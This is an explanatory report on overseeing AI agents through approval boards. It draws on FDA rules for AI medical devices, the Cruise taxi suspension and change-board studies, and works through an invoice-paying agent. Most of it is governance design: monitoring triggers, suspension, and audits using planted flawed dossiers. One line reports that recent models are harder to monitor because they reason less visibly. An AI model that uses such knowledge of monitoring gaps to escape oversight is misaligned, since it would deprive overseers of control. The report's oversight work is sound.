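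Most AI devices use this route. Of the 168 that the agency authorised in 2024, 159 came through 510(k), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). About a third of their predicates were not AI devices. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, so chains of predicates can grow quickly.

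A board can prevent this kind of drift by comparing each new version with the one it originally approved. It can also give every approval an end date, perhaps after a year, so that someone reviews all the small changes together. Certificates of an agent's autonomy level would need renewal for the same reason.

### Plans agreed in advance

Medical regulators allow some changes to an approved device without a new application. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the regulator approves them along with the device. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol with criteria that each modification must meet, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, several years before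 Congress expressly authorised them.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how a plan works. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when this information is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first and to meet the targets set for the original.

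| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed. The new version identified three more patients than the old one, but that could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that it is better. Some of the researchers also work for the manufacturer. A 10-point margin is generous for a program that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, performance could fall by almost 30 points over three updates. The fixed targets and a comparison with the FDA-authorised version stop the losses from adding up.

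Testing two versions on the same cases also saves work, because people need to review only the cases where the versions disagree. Fibresolve's versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients. If two versions of the invoice agent disagreed about 60 of last month's 10,000 invoices, a reviewer would need ten hours to check those 60 at ten minutes each.

A plan for the invoice agent might cover minor updates to the same vendor's model, with the same tools and limits. The team would repeat the 4,742-case test and allow at most one failure, test the agent on every forged letter in its collection, and run the new version in shadow mode for two weeks. If the update failed any of these tests, the team would keep the old version. Some of the test cases should be new each time, or the team may gradually adjust the agent to one familiar set of invoices.

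Manufacturers have been slow to use these plans. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, according to Almarie and colleagues, who think that manufacturers are unsure how to write them. The FDA finished its main guidance on the plans only in December 2024, so more recent figures may differ. The plans also can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, a criticism that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* makes of a proposal to add them to the European Union's law on medical devices. Under the EU's present rules, an update can trigger a completely new assessment, so manufacturers often sell a version that never changes. Such a version is easy to approve, but it gradually becomes less accurate as patients and equipment change.

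### Updates by outside model makers

A change plan depends on the applicant knowing when the system changes, but a company that rents its model from a vendor may not know. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how device manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that an outside developer makes to a model. It also asks which changes need the agency's consent first and which a manufacturer may just record in its own files, according to Arnold & Porter.

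The FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The invoice company's contract could require the vendor to give 60 days' notice of any change and to keep the old version available in the meantime. In 2024 Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers get devices cleared, suggested a technical control to the FDA in which a device repeats a fixed test every night. Suppose the invoice agent processes the same 200 old invoices each night and usually changes its answer on one or two. If it changes 15 answers one morning, the company should find out why before releasing the day's payments. The test can miss a change that affects only unusual cases, so the company still needs the notice period.

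The FDA also proposes confidential files on underlying models. A model's developer would voluntarily send the agency information about the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in medical use and its safeguards, and would commit to announcing updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file without seeing it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the files that gel capsule makers send the FDA so that drug companies can use the capsules without learning the recipe. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not amount to approval of the model, and the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

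The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A capsule maker that refused to disclose it could lose its main customers, but medical devices are a small market for a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users. The files would probably work best if enough manufacturers refused to build on models that lacked them. The developer's promise to announce updates may be the most valuable item in a file, because even a complete file would soon go out of date if the developer didn't keep that promise.

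### Less proof before approval, more monitoring afterwards

If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring, manufacturers might repeat the original tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real cases, and look for a gradual decline in performance. Lenz explains that under the present rules, manufacturers must verify a released device again when they change its design, but a device that uses generative AI might get worse without any distinct change.

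Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also admits that such studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, so its clients have a good reason to want fewer of them. The main objection is that monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to somebody. Monitoring also depends on people who may not do it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

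Whether the trade makes sense depends on how much harm a system can do before monitoring catches it. Suppose the invoice agent made errors in 5% of cases instead of the expected 1%. It would misread 500 invoices in the first month, which clerks could correct in about 83 hours. If it also changed bank details on its own, it would make two or three wrong changes and lose about €100,000, perhaps before the first supplier complained. The trade could therefore work for reading invoices but not for changing bank details. Later evidence is also hard to get from an applicant that already has approval, as with accelerated approval of drugs.

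#### The FDA's pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, announced on 5 December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* describes the pilot as allowing digital health devices to be used before authorisation. The pilot is tied to a new Medicare payment scheme that rewards better results in chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

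Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, which can include authorisation before sale and the usual rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, it asks manufacturers for data showing that the device is adequately safe, a reason to expect a benefit, and a plan for collecting data from real use. Manufacturers also propose a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and devices that could seriously endanger patients are not eligible. The exemption applies only within the Medicare scheme, and the FDA expects manufacturers to apply for ordinary authorisation later.

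The FDA (2026) announced the first participant on 22 July: Dexcom, whose program uses glucose readings to help screen for diabetes. By 21 August the pilot had four participants, out of a possible 40 or so (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*). Two of them, Cadence and Limbic, use generative AI. Cadence's tool helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication. Limbic's voice agent gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to people with depression or anxiety, with a clinician overseeing it (Fierce Healthcare, *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*).

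These products are reaching patients before there is a settled standard for them. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc tool that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the tool uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for decisions, so the dispute may be about what counts as a generative AI device.

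FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) welcomes the pilot but points out an inconsistency. The FDA had recently warned that blood pressure products without its clearance offered no assurance of safety, and now it was prepared to let some reach patients without clearance. The pilot's supervision and data collection partly answer this objection, since a product on open sale would have neither. But reports every six months seem too infrequent for a voice agent that talks to depressed patients and whose model could change several times between reports. The first companies joined only in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to know whether their data will be good enough to replace a study before approval.

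### Deciding when to act

Monitoring protects people only if someone has decided in advance which results require action. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a company's plan should cover how it will detect a change in performance, look for causes such as a shift in the incoming data, and respond to them.

Suppose the board approved the invoice agent's payments at an error rate of 0.1%, counting only errors that get past the software checks. With 10,000 payments a month, the company should expect an average of 10 wrong ones, though some months will have more by chance. If the errors are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur in a fixed period. The table shows how likely the company is to reach each of two possible triggers.

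| Errors in a month | Rate as approved (10 expected) | Rate doubled (20 expected) | Rate tripled (30 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 8% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20 or more | 0.35% | 53% | 98% |

If the agent is working as approved, it will reach 20 errors in a month by chance about once in 24 years. The company can therefore treat 20 as proof that something has changed, and require a clerk's consent for every payment until it finds out what. But this trigger would miss a doubled error rate almost half the time in any one month. A trigger of 15 would catch it nine times in ten, but would also raise about one false alarm a year. So at 15 errors, a reviewer might spend a day reading the cases while the agent keeps working.

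A monthly count is too slow to catch a sudden failure, so four wrong payments in a day should also bring in a reviewer. Normally the company should expect about one error every two days, and four or more in one day would occur by chance less than once in two years.

This monitoring counts only the errors that somebody finds. If the company set its triggers expecting 10 errors but finds only half of those that occur, a doubled error rate will look like the approved one. Checking a random sample of 500 payments a month won't reliably reveal the doubling, because the sample would contain an average of half an error at the approved rate and one error at double that rate. It would reveal a much larger increase, such as an error rate of 5%, which would produce about 25 errors in the sample. To detect smaller changes, the company has to compare its records with bank statements and suppliers' complaints,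 and occasionally plant errors to see how many the reviewers find.

Some events should lead to action the first time they happen. For example, if the agent pays a newly changed account without a person's consent, a safeguard that the board relied on has failed, and the company should suspend the payment step that day.

Reading an agent's reasoning can sometimes reveal a problem before it causes an error. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models are harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

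### Suspension and withdrawal: the Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise's staff met the next day with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the permits Cruise needed to run cars without a driver. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Officials learned of it from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe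 for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise replied that it had shown the complete video. A law firm hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and those at the meeting didn't tell the officials about it. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had also sent a false report to federal regulators. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

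The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full recording. The FAA, by comparison, grounded the 737 MAX about four and a half months after the Lion Air crash, once a second aircraft had crashed. The DMV had already tried a milder measure in August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

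Twenty-two days would still be too long for the invoice agent, which would process more than 7,000 invoices in that time. The DMV did not have the full recording for the first 11 of its 22 days because it relied on the company to show it. The board should therefore be able to read the agent's logs and the bank statements without going through accounts payable, whose staff may be tempted to show a record without pointing out the problem in it.

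The board also needs to limit the disruption suspension causes, so that people are willing to use it. If suspending the payment step stopped all payments, managers would argue about it for days. Instead, the agent could keep preparing payments while two clerks check and release them. One board member could order this on suspicion alone, provided the whole board reviewed the decision within a few days.

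Restoring the agent's autonomy should be harder than suspending it. The applicant should have to explain the failure, correct it and repeat the tests that it has called into question. If nobody can explain what happened, a month without another error is weak evidence that the problem has gone, especially if the error was rare. The board should withdraw the approval altogether if the same fault returns after a correction, or if the applicant has hidden a failure. In the second case, the board can no longer trust the rest of the dossier, and new test results from the applicant won't restore that trust unless someone else has checked them.

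## How to tell whether the board works

An approval board takes up its members' time and delays the projects it examines, so a company should want to know whether it prevents enough harm to justify both. The best-known evidence about boards for ordinary software suggests that it may not.

### The evidence against boards

Many companies have a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that must approve significant changes to software. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey by Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, found that respondents whose teams needed approval from such a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". Low performers release software rarely, recover slowly from failures and have more failed changes. The survey also found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failed changes.

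DORA explains this partly by the size of releases. If every approval takes weeks, a team saves up its changes and releases them together, so more can go wrong at once. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, examined records of more than a million changes at financial firms and found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems (*Implementing Technology Change*, 2021). This part of the argument applies to AI agents too. If a board needs two months to answer, applicants will put a new model, two new tools and a higher payment cap into the same proposal.

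The survey is weaker evidence that boards cause failures. DORA advertised it through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on. Almost 1,000 people answered, each at a single point in time, so the results can show that boards and failures go together but not which came first. DORA observes that organisations often react to bad releases by adding approvals, and in some companies the failures probably led to the board. Also, two of the four measures that define a low performer concern speed, so a board that delayed every release could push a team into that group even if it made the releases safer.

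The survey could also easily miss a real benefit. Respondents reported their failure rates in bands, the lowest being 0 to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 10% of changes to 5% would have left its team in the same band. A board's effect on rare disasters would be even harder to detect, since preventing one in every 10,000 changes would lower the failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Teams can typically repair a failed change, for example by restoring the previous version, but that wouldn't recover money sent to a thief. The survey is therefore a good reason not to send routine changes to a board, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a board should decide on an agent's access to bank details.

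Later work hasn't settled the matter. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 results. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, found that AI use was associated with faster but less stable delivery. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that code written with AI can pile up waiting for manual security reviews. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board had no correlation with failure rates, while "effective" change management was associated with more reliable services. The second finding is partly circular, but the results fit the view that boards do worst when they have to review every change.

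### Routine changes without a board

DORA recommends that a colleague review each routine change and that software test it automatically. The board would then advise on the process and decide questions that involve a real trade-off between speed and risk.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has gone further and lets software approve some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first excludes sensitive code and then estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. A language model reads the remaining changes and accepts one only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of danger. Changes that fail a check go to a person. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000 of them. Production incidents were a fiftieth as common among the changes it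 reviewed as among the others.

Meta chose these changes for their low risk, so that doesn't make the software fifty times as careful as a person. Sorting changes by risk also misses some faults. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) tested an earlier way of scoring changes at Meta and found that holding back the riskiest half would catch 84.6% of severe faults and miss the 15.4% that came from the half that looked safer. A company that exempts routine changes from its board should therefore keep counting how many of those changes fail.

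### Measures and what they hide

A board can keep five simple measures of its own work, but each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals refused or approved with conditions | Whether the board ever changes the outcome | Weak proposals that applicants withheld; trivial conditions |
| Waiting time | What the board costs sound projects | Whether anyone was reading the dossier during the wait |
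| Incidents in approved and exempt agents | Whether dangerous agents get through | Failures that nobody noticed; differences in risk between the groups |
| Agents found running without approval | Whether people avoid the board | Agents that nobody found |
| Decisions overruled | Whether refusals hold | Refusals that members avoided because they expected to lose |

The refusal rate is the easiest measure to misread, because a low rate doesn't always mean a lax board. In the FCA's sample, change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. The regulator reasonably asked whether these boards were checking changes or only scheduling them. A strict board could have a similar record if staff held back the proposals it would refuse. Suppose two companies each have 100 ideas for agents, ten of them dangerous. At the first, staff know the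 board is strict and drop eight of the dangerous ideas, and the board refuses the other two. At the second, staff submit everything, and the board catches only two of the ten. Both boards refuse about 2% of proposals, but the second approves eight dangerous agents.

To tell these cases apart, the company can record early enquiries, withdrawn drafts and changes that applicants make before a decision. These records need careful interpretation. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed papers that authors resubmitted after ethics reviewers at an AI conference had raised concerns. Large revisions didn't necessarily mean that the review had redirected the research. The method could also miss projects that authors had abandoned because of a concern, and the review may have affected those most.

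Waiting time gives some idea of the cost of false refusals. The invoice agent would save about €28,000 a month, so if it is safe, a three-week delay costs the company nearly €20,000. The board should record its own review time separately from the time the applicant spent collecting missing evidence.

Comparing incidents in approved and exempt agents has the same problem as Meta's figures, but in the opposite direction. At the FCA's firms, 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, even though major changes generally got more scrutiny. Major changes were also more complex, so the scrutiny may still have helped. A fairer check is to send a random sample of exempt proposals to the full board. If the company exempts 200 proposals a year and the board would have approved all of a random 20, the company can be 95% confident that the board would have refused no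 more than about 14% of the rest.

Two separate searches for agents that never came to the board are much more useful than one, because the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many agents both missed. Suppose the security team finds 20 unapproved agents in login records and the finance team finds 15 in software bills, including 10 that the security team also found. The finance team found half of the agents on the security team's list, so it probably found about half of all the unapproved agents, which makes about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. The estimate will be too low if agents that are easy to find in login records are also easy to find in bills. Both searches may miss an agent that a supplier has added to software the company already uses, and most firms in the FCA's review didn't effectively track changes by suppliers.

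### Testing the board with flawed dossiers

The measures above depend on failures that come to light. The company can learn about hidden failures by sending the board proposals it knows are flawed, as American investigators did with three research ethics boards in a 2009 test.

An auditor could test the board by taking an old dossier, changing the names and planting one serious flaw. For example, the 3,000 test invoices might come from only 30 suppliers, or one clerk might carry out two checks that the safety case treats as independent. Members should know that such tests take place, but not when. The board's secretary should know which dossiers are fake, so that approving one can't start a real agent.

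The auditor should first tell a specialist that the dossier contains a flaw and ask them to find it. If the specialist can't, the test is probably unfair. A refusal should count as a catch only if the board's written reasons mention the planted flaw. The auditor also needs to include some sound dossiers, because a board that refused everything would catch every flaw.

If the board catches seven of the ten flawed dossiers it is given, its measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be well above or below that.

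| Flawed dossiers caught | Range for the true detection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 28 of 40 | 53% to 83% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |

At ten tests a year, the company would need four years to reach the second row, and by then the board might have different members. Ten companies could instead share a set of dossiers and pool their results within a year. The pooled results would give a good estimate for the average board, but one of the ten could still be much worse than the rest.

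Ten tests can still disprove a very optimistic claim. If the earlier assumptions about its members were right, the invoice company's board would refuse 97% of flawed proposals, and it would refuse seven or fewer out of ten only about three times in 1,000. Refusing only seven would therefore be strong evidence that the members notice less than the company assumed, or that they overlook the same flaws.

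Computer scientists have used planted errors to test AI reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes an AI system that reviewed papers for the AAAI-26 conference. The researchers inserted errors into published papers and found that the system caught significantly more of them than a language model alone did. A company could run a similar system on hundreds of flawed dossiers quite cheaply and use it to screen real ones before the board meets. The company would still have to test the board separately. In either test, an auditor can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of.

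### Signs of failure and what to do about them

Some failures are visible in the board's own files. If every approval gives the same reasons, members may have stopped reading the proposals. To check, an auditor can take ten approvals, remove the names, and ask someone to match each set of reasons to its proposal. Guessing would get one right on average, so a score of one or two suggests that the reasons have little to do with the proposals.

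People who review AI agents' work may well become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so a longer wait didn't mean closer scrutiny. Approval of human programmers' code fell over the same period, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of the code's quality. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. A board could do both, and also put a planted dossier into any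 long run.

Conditions that nobody checks are a more serious problem, because the board may have approved the agent only because of them. At the AI conference, authors had a reason to make concessions while reviewers could still affect the decision, but reviewers lost this influence once they rejected the paper. A board similarly loses influence once it approves an agent. Each condition should therefore specify a responsible person, a deadline and the proof required, and the payment system should reject the agent's credentials if the proof doesn't arrive in time. Once a year, the auditor can pick ten conditions and ask to see the proof.

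A board that often reviews agents after launch is only keeping records. The company can detect this by comparing the date of each approval with the date the agent first used its credentials. Emergencies are the usual excuse, and sometimes a valid one. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, and that a change may escape review if its approver is away for days. It recommends a backup approver for riskier changes. The invoice company could let one board member approve an urgent change for 72 hours, after which the approval would lapse unless the full board had agreed to the change. If more than one change in ten took this route, the board should speed up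 its ordinary procedure.

An increase in exemptions is harder to judge, because a board should exempt more proposals as it learns which ones are harmless. Meta relaxed its system's risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but it assesses each automated source of AI-written changes separately. A source qualifies for exemption only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents and people reversed or rejected few of its changes. Meta also caps the number of changes a source can release each day and permanently blocks some sources that have caused incidents. The invoice company could likewise let each exemption expire after a year, renew it only if the agents it covers have a clean record, and cancel it after a serious incident. Someone outside the departments that benefit should make these decisions.
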